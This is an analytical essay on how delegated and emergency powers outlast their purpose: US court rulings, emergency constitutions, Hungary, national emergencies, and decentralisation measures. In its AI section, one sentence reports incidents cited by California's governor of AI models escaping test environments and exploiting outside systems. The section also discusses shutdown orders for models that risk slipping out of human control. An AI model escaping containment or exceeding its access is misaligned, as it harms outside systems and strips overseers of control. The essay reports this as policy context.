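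Gorsuch and Barrett had both raised the difficulty of taking back delegated power at the hearing in November 2025, and Gorsuch developed the point in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He compared Congress to a private person who employs an agent. English judges held in 1841 that the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owners' credit without express authority, even in a sudden emergency. If an agent oversteps, a private employer can at least withdraw the authority for the future. Gorsuch argued that Congress may find this almost impossible, because a president who values his own power has a strong incentive to veto the attempt.

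If he is right, the two mistakes that a court can make have unequal costs. A court that wrongly denies the president a power makes an error that Congress can correct by simple majority, with a president eager to sign. A court that wrongly grants the power may saddle Congress with it for decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrongful denial lasts 2 years and a wrongful grant 20, and that each does equal harm per year. If p is the probability that Congress meant to delegate the power, the court should recognise it only when

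(1 − p) × 20 < p × 2

that is, when p is above about 91%. This is roughly what a demand for "clear" authorisation amounts to. The result depends on the assumption of equal harm. In a real emergency, two years without a needed power could do more damage than twenty years with an unneeded one.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports. Richard Nixon had put a 10% duty on almost all imports in 1971, an appeals court upheld it under an earlier statute with the same wording, and Congress re-enacted that wording two years after the court's decision. In 1976 the Supreme Court had unanimously allowed fees on imported oil under a law that referred only to "adjusting" imports. Kavanaugh added that under the majority's reading a president may block every import from China but may not charge a one-dollar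 tariff. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from an embargo because it raises revenue. An embargo may hurt an importer more, but the distinction matters for the division of power because only the tariff collects money from citizens without a vote by their representatives.

Kavanaugh also predicted that the ruling would change little, because the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box". The same day, Trump ordered a 10% duty on most imports under another statute, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 caps such a surcharge at 15% and ends it after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend it, whereas under the emergency act, as the government read it, tariffs would have continued until two thirds of both chambers voted to stop them. But Section 122 does not expressly forbid a president from proclaiming a new surcharge when the old one lapses, and other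 laws allow tariffs with no fixed end once an official has completed an investigation.

### Budgets, confirmations and expiry dates

Kavanaugh rejected the claim that Congress needs a two-thirds majority to restrain a president, and wrote that Congress "is not a helpless bystander". It can refuse the yearly funds that officials need to carry out a policy, hold up nominations and summon officials to hearings. He cited laws that barred the executive from spending money to bring Guantánamo detainees into the United States or to aid the Contra rebels in Nicaragua.

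Congress can restrain a president more easily through the budget, because either chamber can refuse new spending by itself and a veto cannot create money. This works best against powers that are expensive to use, but tariffs raise money. Congress could stop paying the customs officers who collect them, but those officers also look for smuggled drugs. The Contra example is also less reassuring than Kavanaugh suggests, because officials in Ronald Reagan's administration kept funding the rebels with the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran. And in 2019, Trump declared the border emergency after Congress had used its budget power to refuse him most of the money he wanted.

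Confirmations give Congress less control over the authority it has delegated. The Senate can make a president bargain to get his nominees confirmed, but once an official takes office, only the president can remove him, unless Congress does so by impeachment.

Expiry dates are the best of these answers when they work automatically. *Delegation Running Ratchet* contrasts Section 122, under which the power lapses by itself, with the National Emergencies Act, under which Congress has to act to end an emergency and the president can veto its decision. The president can also renew an emergency himself when it reaches the one-year limit, although Kavanaugh counted that limit as a restraint. Congress has to write in an expiry date at the start, when it trusts the agent most, because adding one later means getting past a possible veto.

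Some delegated powers are therefore harder to take back than others. The problem is severe when a power pays for itself and has no end date, and mild when it needs new funding every year. Gorsuch himself acknowledged that Congress might use its control of the budget to influence a president, or to bargain for his signature on a repeal.

### Who may dismiss the head of an agency

Congress could also safeguard its authority by delegating to officials whom the president could not dismiss at will. A president loses less when Congress takes power back from people he does not control, so he has less reason to veto the bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners with seven-year terms. The statute allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining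 Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court sided with President Trump by six to three. Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be free to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties, and the majority classed all of this as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling explicitly overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. The majority did not decide whether the ruling applies to the Federal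 Reserve (the American central bank) or to specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

Roberts presented the ruling as a return to accountability, because voters know whom to blame and remove if one person controls the executive. He argued that shielding commissioners from dismissal by the president does not make them answer to the public, and often makes them more subservient to Congress. In a concurring opinion, Gorsuch added the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, who apparently owed his seat more to party loyalty than to expertise. Protection from the president had not made Humphrey independent of industry, since he had close connections with lumber firms that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

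The other reading is that the public lost something Congress had meant it to have. Sotomayor wrote in dissent that independence was "centrally important to Congress in creating these agencies". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) lists what some of these agencies do, such as protecting people from discrimination at work and from unsafe toys. Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of the worry. He wrote that after the ruling the president can effectively exercise all the power Congress has given these agencies, which includes making rules and settling disputes as well as enforcing laws. He asked whether Congress would have delegated so much had it known this, and whether it could realistically respond now.

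As in *Chadha*, the Court removed a condition and left the delegated power in place. A newly elected president can now replace commissioners at once, so voters can change an agency's policies sooner. But every president also has more to lose from a law that shrinks an agency, and so more reason to veto it, which makes the delegated power harder to take back. The threat of being voted out is also weak for a second-term president, who cannot run again.

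### Central banks, where resistance is the purpose

Governments make central banks independent because they want the delegation to be hard to undo. Robert Barro and David Gordon set out the reason in a 1983 model. In a simple version, a government chooses inflation π to maximise

b(π − πᵉ) − (a/2)π²

where πᵉ is the inflation people expect, b is the benefit of surprising them (prices run ahead of wages, so firms hire more), and a is how much the government dislikes inflation. Whatever people expect, the government's best choice is π = b/a. People work this out and expect b/a, so nobody is surprised. With b = 4 and a = 1, the country gets 4% inflation and no extra jobs. Zero inflation would be better for everyone, but a promise of it isn't credible, because the government would gain by breaking the promise as soon as people believed it.

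Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The stronger the banker's dislike, the lower inflation will be. The arrangement fails if the government can overrule the banker before an election, so the government has to give up some of its power to intervene.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that, among developed countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. Adam Posen replied that a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation could produce both central bank independence and low inflation. If he is right, independence lasts because a powerful interest defends it, and the law matters less than it seems to.

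American law on this point is unsettled. On the day of the FTC ruling, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her post during the litigation, Texas Standard reported. The Court ruled on the narrow ground that the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

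A central bank's independence is easier to defend than a president's control over tariffs. The bank has a narrow task, the public can check the inflation figures every month, and the bankers have no veto over a law that would end their independence. Countries also differ in how hard they have made it to take this power back. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and Parliament could take back control of interest rates with an ordinary act. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if all member states agree.

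## How emergency powers outlast emergencies

Legislatures usually debate for weeks before delegating a power, but in a state of emergency they can transfer one in an afternoon. The transfer is meant to be temporary, though few dangers end on a particular day, and many laws let the person who would lose the powers decide whether the danger has passed.

### From declaration to ordinary law

About 90% of the world's constitutions contain rules for emergencies. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compare 351 current and former constitutions. They find that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014.

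In 1950, 59% of constitutions with emergency rules let the head of state declare an emergency, and by 2017 the share had risen to 81%. The share requiring another body, usually a chamber of the legislature, to approve the declaration rose less, from 44% to 56%.

Declaring an emergency transfers powers to the government. About seven constitutions in ten let the government suspend basic rights during an emergency, and many let it rule by decree, censor the press or use soldiers inside the country. Some also protect the government from removal. Armenia's 1995 constitution ruled out a vote of no confidence during an emergency, so parliament could not dismiss the government while it held these extra powers.

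Parliaments and courts can review what the government does, but a parliament can do so only while it sits. Under the constitution of Germany's Weimar Republic, the president could issue emergency decrees and parliament could cancel them by simple majority. After parliament cancelled a budget decree in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued much the same decree again. By 2017, only 15% of constitutions with emergency provisions expressly prohibited dissolving the legislature during an emergency. Judges usually keep their posts but tend to defer to the government until the danger is over. In 1944, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

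After weeks or months, someone has to decide whether to renew a state of emergency. In 1979, just under 19% of constitutions set a time limit on emergencies and required the legislature to approve any extension. By 2017 the share had risen to about 36%, so most constitutions still lacked this protection.

Emergency powers that a government renews often enough can end up in ordinary law. In November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge. Parliament lawfully voted to renew or re-enact it for a quarter of a century, and then the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of its powers permanent.

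### Whether rules can bind in a crisis

The Roman Republic had an emergency office, the dictatorship, with a limited term. When the Senate saw a grave danger, it asked one of the two consuls to name a dictator, and by custom the consul named somebody other than himself. The dictator commanded the army and could overrule other officials, but they stayed in office, and his power ended when he finished his task or after six months at most. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an invading army in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks. The Romans appointed dozens of dictators over the next two and a half centuries, and ancient historians record none of them refusing to leave office.

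Under the Roman dictatorship, one person declared the emergency and another used the powers, which expired after six months without a vote. But that limit depended on soldiers being more loyal to the Republic than to their general. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, after winning a civil war. No official had the force to hold either of them to the six-month limit.

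The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that such limits must fail whenever the danger is serious. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that a law can describe only the dangers its drafters foresaw, and that the worst dangers are unforeseen. Someone therefore has to judge when the ordinary law no longer applies, and no rule can settle this in advance. Schmitt considered whoever makes that judgement the real ruler, whatever powers the constitution gives voters and parliaments. He joined the Nazi party in 1933. That year, Hindenburg suspended basic rights by emergency decree after a fire in the parliament building, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

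People who reject Schmitt's politics have made a similar argument. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislators and judges lack the information and speed to restrain a president in a crisis, and so defer to him. They think elections and public opinion restrain presidents much more than legal rules do.

The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule that accepts part of this argument. Under the plan in his article *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a president could act alone after a major attack, but only for a week or two, until Congress could meet and vote. Congress could then continue the emergency for two months by simple majority. Every two months after that, the required majority would rise, up to 80%. In the Senate, if all 100 members voted and the vice president had no casting vote, the numbers would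 be:

| Stage of the emergency | Majority needed to continue it | Senators who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| First two months after the vote | more than 50% | 50 |
| Third and fourth months | 60% | 41 |
| Fifth and sixth months | 70% | 31 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 21 |

Under current American law, by contrast, ending an emergency over the president's veto takes the votes of 67 senators. South Africa already has a milder version of Ackerman's plan. Its constitution lets an emergency run for 21 days without parliament's approval. The first extension requires a simple majority and any later one requires 60%, and no extension can exceed three months.

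Ackerman's plan shows a gap in Schmitt's argument. Even if Schmitt is right that somebody has to act before a rule can be written for the situation, it doesn't follow that the same person must decide, six months later, whether the emergency should continue. By then the danger is no longer unforeseen and the legislature has had time to study it.

A ruler with a loyal army could ignore a vote against his emergency powers, just as he could ignore an election. But with a fixed deadline, officials and soldiers at least know the day his orders lose their legal basis. Losing that basis can matter a good deal, as it did in South Korea in December 2024, when the president lifted martial law hours after parliament voted against it.

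Strict limits might also push governments to act outside the law. The evidence is contradictory. In 1996, the political scientist Christian Davenport found that governments were less repressive if their constitutions had emergency provisions. In 2004, Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found more human rights abuses where those provisions restricted the executive more tightly. The second result may mean that tight limits provoke abuse, or that countries with a history of abuse write tighter limits.

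### An index of emergency powers

Bjørnskov and Voigt built their Index of Emergency Powers to compare what different constitutions permit. The index is the average of six items, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most favourable to the executive. The last column below gives scores for an invented country whose prime minister can declare an emergency over any "general danger", subject to parliament's approval, and can then suspend some rights.

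| Item | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | the legislature or a court declares | the government declares | 1 |
| Approval | the legislature or a court must approve | nobody needs to approve | 0 |
| Grounds | only war or natural disaster | "internal security" or "general danger" | 1 |
| Dissolution | parliament stays | the government can dissolve parliament | 0 |
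| Rights | the government can suspend none | it can suspend all | 0.67 |
| Property and press | no censorship or uncompensated seizure | both | 0 |

The scores add up to 2.67, so the index is 2.67 / 6, or about 0.44. If the country stopped requiring parliament's approval, its index would rise to 0.61. The first three items measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the last three measure what it gains by doing so.

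Ghana's 1957 independence constitution scored 0.14, and its 1969 constitution scored 0.51. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. Dictatorships and democracies have the same average score, 0.31. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that dictatorships' scores may be no higher because autocrats can overstep the text without political consequences, or because a common international style of emergency constitution has developed.

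The index covers only what constitutions say, so it leaves out powers granted by ordinary statutes, including most American emergency law. It also gives all six items equal weight, although dissolving parliament removes the main body that could object to everything else. None of the items records how an emergency ends. A country with Rome's six-month limit could score the same as one with no limit, so the index is of little use for predicting which emergencies will last.

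### Whether extra powers save lives

Governments justify emergency powers by the lives they save. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this on natural disasters, since no government can stage an earthquake as a pretext. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each covering one country in a year when a disaster affected at least one inhabitant in a thousand. In simplified form, they estimated

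ln(killed) = α + β·ln(affected) + γ·INEP + controls + error

where INEP is the index and the controls include income, population and form of government. Because the equation accounts for how many people each disaster affected, γ measures whether disasters of similar size killed more people under some constitutions than under others. Bjørnskov and Voigt estimated it separately for the two halves of the index.

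More people died where the constitution gave the government more powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this link. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect overall, but more people died in earthquakes and floods where declaring one was easy.

Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use emergency powers for purposes other than rescue. For example, after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed "emergency taxes" and turned his new government into one of the region's longest dictatorships.

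But they also found that the link between powers and deaths was about the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which makes a causal reading harder. If the powers themselves caused deaths, for instance because censors suppressed warnings, the link should be stronger when a declaration had activated them. The wording of the constitution may instead be a sign of something else, such as politicians who give themselves wide powers and also neglect building codes and ambulances.

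The study does not establish that emergency powers cause deaths, though a causal link remains possible. Governments may use such powers without formally declaring an emergency, and the estimates for declared emergencies were too imprecise to rule out a real difference. The study is better evidence against the official justification, because if wide powers saved many lives, we would expect fewer deaths in the countries that have them.

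### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree*, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. An earlier edition of the paper put the figure at 59%. Both figures are relative increases, so they don't mean that most emergencies damage democracy. If the risk of decline were 4% in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%.

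Emergencies could also accompany democratic decline without causing it. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic collapse can cause both an emergency and a decline. One test is to check whether democracy was already declining before the declaration, and then to compare countries that declared an emergency only with countries that had been on the same path but did not declare one. If both groups then decline equally, the emergency did not cause the decline.

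The Covid-19 pandemic came close to such a test, because the virus reached almost every country regardless of its leader's plans. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) rated governments' responses in April 2020 against nine standards, including whether new executive powers had an end date and whether the legislature could still do its work. The researchers considered 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline and judged that another 47 had responded in ways unlikely to threaten democracy in the long run.

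Twenty-six countries were already in substantial democratic decline before the pandemic, and Lührmann and colleagues rated them one risk level higher. Their index was a forecast, so it does not show how many of the 48 countries declined. But the number of low-risk countries does show that a government can handle a severe emergency without dismantling the checks on its power. The danger is greatest when the emergency coincides with a leader who already wants fewer checks. Emergency powers can still do harm where the decline began before the emergency, because such a leader still needs a lawful way to remove checks and the emergency provides one.

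### Hungary's rule by decree

Hungary had both conditions. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party had controlled parliament since 2010 and written the 2011 constitution that scored 0.71. Based on 2019 data, the research institute behind *Pandemic Backsliding* had already stopped classing the country as a democracy. On 30 March 2020, parliament passed a law letting Orbán rule by decree with no end date. Lührmann and colleagues report that the law also allowed prison sentences of up to five years for reporting about Covid-19.

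In June 2020 Hungary's parliament repealed the law that had given Viktor Orbán emergency powers during the pandemic, which critics had feared he would never give back. At the same time, it let the government declare a new kind of health emergency without parliamentary approval. In November 2020 the government declared another general emergency over the pandemic, which was renewed until the middle of 2022. In May 2022, as that emergency was about to end, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify an emergency. Within hours the government declared one over the war in Ukraine, and it soon used it to impose special taxes by decree on the profits of banks and energy companies. Parliament was still extending that emergency in 2025.

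The danger changed from a virus to a war, but the power to rule by decree continued with only short interruptions. Someone who checked in July 2020 would have concluded that the system had corrected itself. Judging whether a power has ended requires looking at the powers a government holds over several years, whatever emergency it cites.

Ackerman's proposal to require rising majorities to renew emergency powers restrains a government only if the constitution is at least as hard to change. In Hungary in March 2020, 137 of the 199 members of parliament voted for rule by decree. They could have renewed it at 60%, but not at 70%, which takes 140 votes. But amending the constitution took only two thirds, or 133 votes, so the same members could have abolished the 70% requirement before it stopped them.

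### American emergencies that never end

The United States tried to solve this problem through legislation. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four emergencies were still in effect, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones.

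Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can declare an emergency alone. He must announce it publicly, but the act does not define an emergency. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that the act does not describe the resulting powers either, because they are scattered through other laws. Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress is meant to review each one every six months, but Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* mentions reports that found no evidence that Congress had done this properly. Congress lost its power to end an emergency by simple majority after the *Chadha* ruling.

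The number of emergencies has since grown. The Federation of American Scientists' *eye on emergencies* (2021) counted 38 in effect in February 2021, and The Preamble later counted 48. President Donald Trump declared another on 27 August 2026 to keep the power grid free of foreign equipment that could allow sabotage, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*. The first entry in the June 2026 edition of the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* is Jimmy Carter's November 1979 order blocking Iranian government property, which Trump renewed in November 2025. The next is a 1980 emergency over trade with Iran. A presidential order in January 1981 revoked the trade prohibitions but left the emergency in effect.

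Most of these emergencies authorise financial sanctions on particular foreigners, so the total exaggerates their effect on American life, but they show how renewal becomes a habit. Every president since 2001 has renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the related sanctions at the Treasury, wrote that letting the authority lapse was "unthinkable" and reopening it was "problematic". Signing the notice each September does the president no visible political harm, but if he let the emergency lapse and an attack followed, his opponents would blame him.

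In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) argues that Trump has made emergency powers a routine tool of domestic policy. Excluding orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute at issue in *Learning Resources*, he finds that Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in one year as any predecessor had in a whole presidency. Diamond counts only orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so he misses some uses of emergency power and may include some orders that mention an emergency in passing.

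His main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office. Trump cited insufficient energy production, then renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Meanwhile, the administration was obstructing wind farms, and its hostility contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity. It would have had little reason to do this if it believed the country was dangerously short of electricity.

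Courts can stop a president who goes beyond what an emergency statute allows, as the Supreme Court did over tariffs, but they are much more reluctant to ask whether the emergency exists. Diamond writes that a president can use nearly 100 statutory powers just by declaring an emergency, which leaves judges almost no standard for reviewing the action. He wants judges to demand evidence and hold hearings when a government has repeatedly declared doubtful emergencies. In one precedent, a judge appointed by Trump blocked his use of the National Guard in Oregon, finding that the president's account was "simply untethered to facts". But courts take months and depend on the government for much of the evidence.

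Congress could make emergencies expire by default. A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would have ended each new emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it. Congress would then not have needed to pass a resolution, which the president could veto, to end an emergency. The president could still have vetoed Lee's bill.

Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to use this opportunity to begin such reforms. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Without Republican votes, they would be 11 votes short of overriding a veto in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House. They would do better to attach limits to a budget that the president needs, or to write a law that takes effect under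 his successor, since Trump has less reason to fight for powers he will not hold.

### Emergency powers over AI

Several American politicians now want emergency powers over artificial intelligence. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for stricter rules in California. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had vetoed a shutdown power in 2024 but revived the idea in September (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

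The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain its AI system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. In such a case, waiting a week for a court hearing could make a shutdown order pointless.

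The proposal has more limits than most emergency laws. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
- The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it.
- Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed.
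- The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every shutdown afterwards and update its guidance.

The withdrawal rule is the weakest of these, because somebody has to decide that the danger has passed, and officials who ordered a shutdown have little to gain from ending it early. If they lift the shutdown and the model then causes a disaster, they will share the blame. The cap on self-improvement responds to a lasting feature of the technology, so it is a permanent power to regulate and should go through the slower procedures for ordinary rules. If the legislature passes the cap together with the shutdown power, a future governor might defend a long-term restriction with arguments that apply only to an emergency.

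Newsom's AI safety recommendations have no legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A separate ballot initiative proposed to let a state commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm from AI, according to the summary in *All Initiatives* from the Legislative Analyst's Office.

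Federal law could limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. This would affect the testing rules more directly than the shutdown power. One of the sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

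The federal executive has already intervened without a detailed law of this kind. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises an executive order on AI for relying on broad presidential discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In the same month, June 2026, the government issued a directive to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) assesses the directive as part of a regulatory approach that lacks settled procedures. These interventions are a good argument for writing emergency powers down in advance. If a government is going to stop dangerous models anyway, developers and the public are safer when a statute defines what evidence the government needs and which court will hear an appeal.

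On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. The declaration had no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). Sanders wants Congress to pass an ordinary statute. His bill, announced in September, would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). It has stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee, and he plans to bring it back in January.

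Unlike his bill, a real emergency declaration would let the president choose among powers that Congress wrote for other dangers and keep the emergency in force indefinitely. A bill needs a majority in both chambers, but Congress can decide exactly what it prohibits and who enforces it. People who fear that AI will concentrate power have particular reason to prefer the bill.

### Speed, triggers and expiry dates

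Some dangers grow faster than a legislature can act. If infections double every three days, they increase about 25-fold during a two-week debate. A government that waits may then need harsher restrictions for longer than one that acted on the first day. Legal emergency powers can also restrain a government that would otherwise improvise. Voigt suggests that they protect citizens and politicians from the urge to "do something" after a disaster, and make the government's behaviour more predictable. He also thinks that measures passed as ordinary statutes are more likely to become permanent.

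These are good reasons to let one person declare an emergency, but they don't justify letting the same person extend it. The epidemic that grew 25-fold in two weeks will still be there in the third week, but by then parliament can meet and the health ministry can publish its figures.

An objective trigger ties a power to a fact that outsiders can check, such as the share of hospital beds in use. This makes false emergencies harder to declare. However, the government may control the figures, and Schmitt was right that nobody can list every danger in advance. A sensible compromise is to allow a broad description of the danger for the first few weeks and require a measurable condition for every renewal. By then officials understand the danger and can say which number must fall before they give up the powers.

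A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Lührmann and colleagues count a fixed time limit as best practice in an emergency. Its effect depends heavily on who can renew the power. Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president both holds the powers and decides whether to renew the emergency. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and those still in force expired in March 2022.

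Emergency powers can outlast an emergency even when the legislature must vote to renew them. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, which a leak revealed to the public in 2013. That provision lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates give legislators a chance to end a power, but they seldom do so unless they have learned how officials used it.

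California could make each AI shutdown order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it based on published evidence. Officials could still stop a dangerous model within the hour. To extend the order, they would have to convince a judge that the model was still dangerous, and the developer would not have to prove that it was safe.

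## When decentralised systems are controlled by a few

In false decentralisation, a group has no official leaders, or gives thousands of people a vote, but the same few people settle most questions. A state of emergency usually begins with a public declaration, so people know who gained power and whom to ask for it back. False decentralisation involves no such declaration, and the other members can do little about it until they find out who is making the decisions.

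### Leaderless groups and relocated offices

The American feminist Jo Freeman described the problem in her early 1970s essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*. Many women's liberation groups had no officers or formal votes, in reaction to what they saw as an overstructured society. Freeman noticed that friends within such a group talked between meetings, listened to each other more than to the rest, and so tended to get their way. Newcomers could see whose suggestions prevailed, but they couldn't vote those women out because the women held no office. Freeman thought the women were friends who took part in the same politics, not conspirators.

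Her remedy was to write down the rules of decision-making and make them available to everyone. In a passage reprinted in FLOSS Manuals' *Collaborative Futures*, she concedes that this usually leaves the informal circle in place, but says it keeps the circle from dominating and gives members some means of attacking it if it ignores them. Michels had found oligarchy in a party with plenty of written rules, so rules are not enough to prevent it, but they at least let a party congress vote against a named treasurer.

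Governments can appear to decentralise by moving offices while keeping control of decisions. Britain's driver licensing agency is based in Swansea, Wales, but answers to ministers in London. Its location brought jobs to Swansea but gave Welsh voters no say over licensing. Devolution, by contrast, gave Wales a legislature with its own powers. In 2023 the Welsh government lowered the default speed limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 miles an hour, although the prime minister in London criticised the policy. Authority has moved only if the local body can make and carry out a decision that the centre dislikes.

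### Three measures of concentration

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people hold something, such as votes. It averages the differences between all pairs of holders:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the amount holder i has, n is the number of holders and x̄ is their average holding. G is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one of many holders has nearly everything.

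The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders whose combined share passes a threshold, usually half. A low number means that few holders need to agree to control the system.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter makes the difference. A voter is a swing voter in each coalition that has enough votes to win but would lose without them. A voter's index is their share of all these swings.

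Suppose Ann has 50 votes in a company, Ben has 49 and Cat has 1, and a decision needs 51. Three coalitions can win: Ann with Ben, Ann with Cat, and all three together. Ann is a swing voter in all three. Ben is one only in the coalition with Ann alone, and so is Cat. Of the five swings, Ann has 3/5 and the others 1/5 each, so Ben's 49 votes give him no more power than Cat's single vote. Now suppose Ben sells one vote to Ann:

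| Votes of Ann, Ben and Cat | Gini | Nakamoto | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 0.327 | 2 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The Gini coefficient barely changes, although Ann can now decide everything alone. It can also rise when an organisation whose members hold thousands of votes each gives a single vote to each of many newcomers, even though this doesn't strengthen the largest holder. It is therefore a poor guide to who controls decisions. The other two measures are better guides, but both count every name on the register as a separate person who votes independently, so none of the three can detect whether Ben always votes as Ann tells him.

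### Liquid democracy

Liquid democracy, also called fluid democracy, lets each person vote directly or pass the vote to someone else, who can pass it on. If Ben delegates to Ann and Ann delegates to Cat, Cat casts three votes. Unlike voters in a parliamentary election, Ben can take his vote back whenever he likes. The system appeals to people who lack the time to study every question but know someone who has studied the one being decided.

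However, delegation can make a group's decisions worse even if everyone delegates to a better judge. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

which is about 98%. If everyone instead delegates to one voter who is right 90% of the time, the group is right 90% of the time. Each person has exchanged a 60% judgement for a 90% one, but separate mistakes no longer cancel out.

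A little delegation would have helped. If only four people delegate to the expert and everyone else votes, the group is right about 99% of the time, but if twenty delegate to her, that falls to about 93%. But no delegator knows how many others have chosen her.

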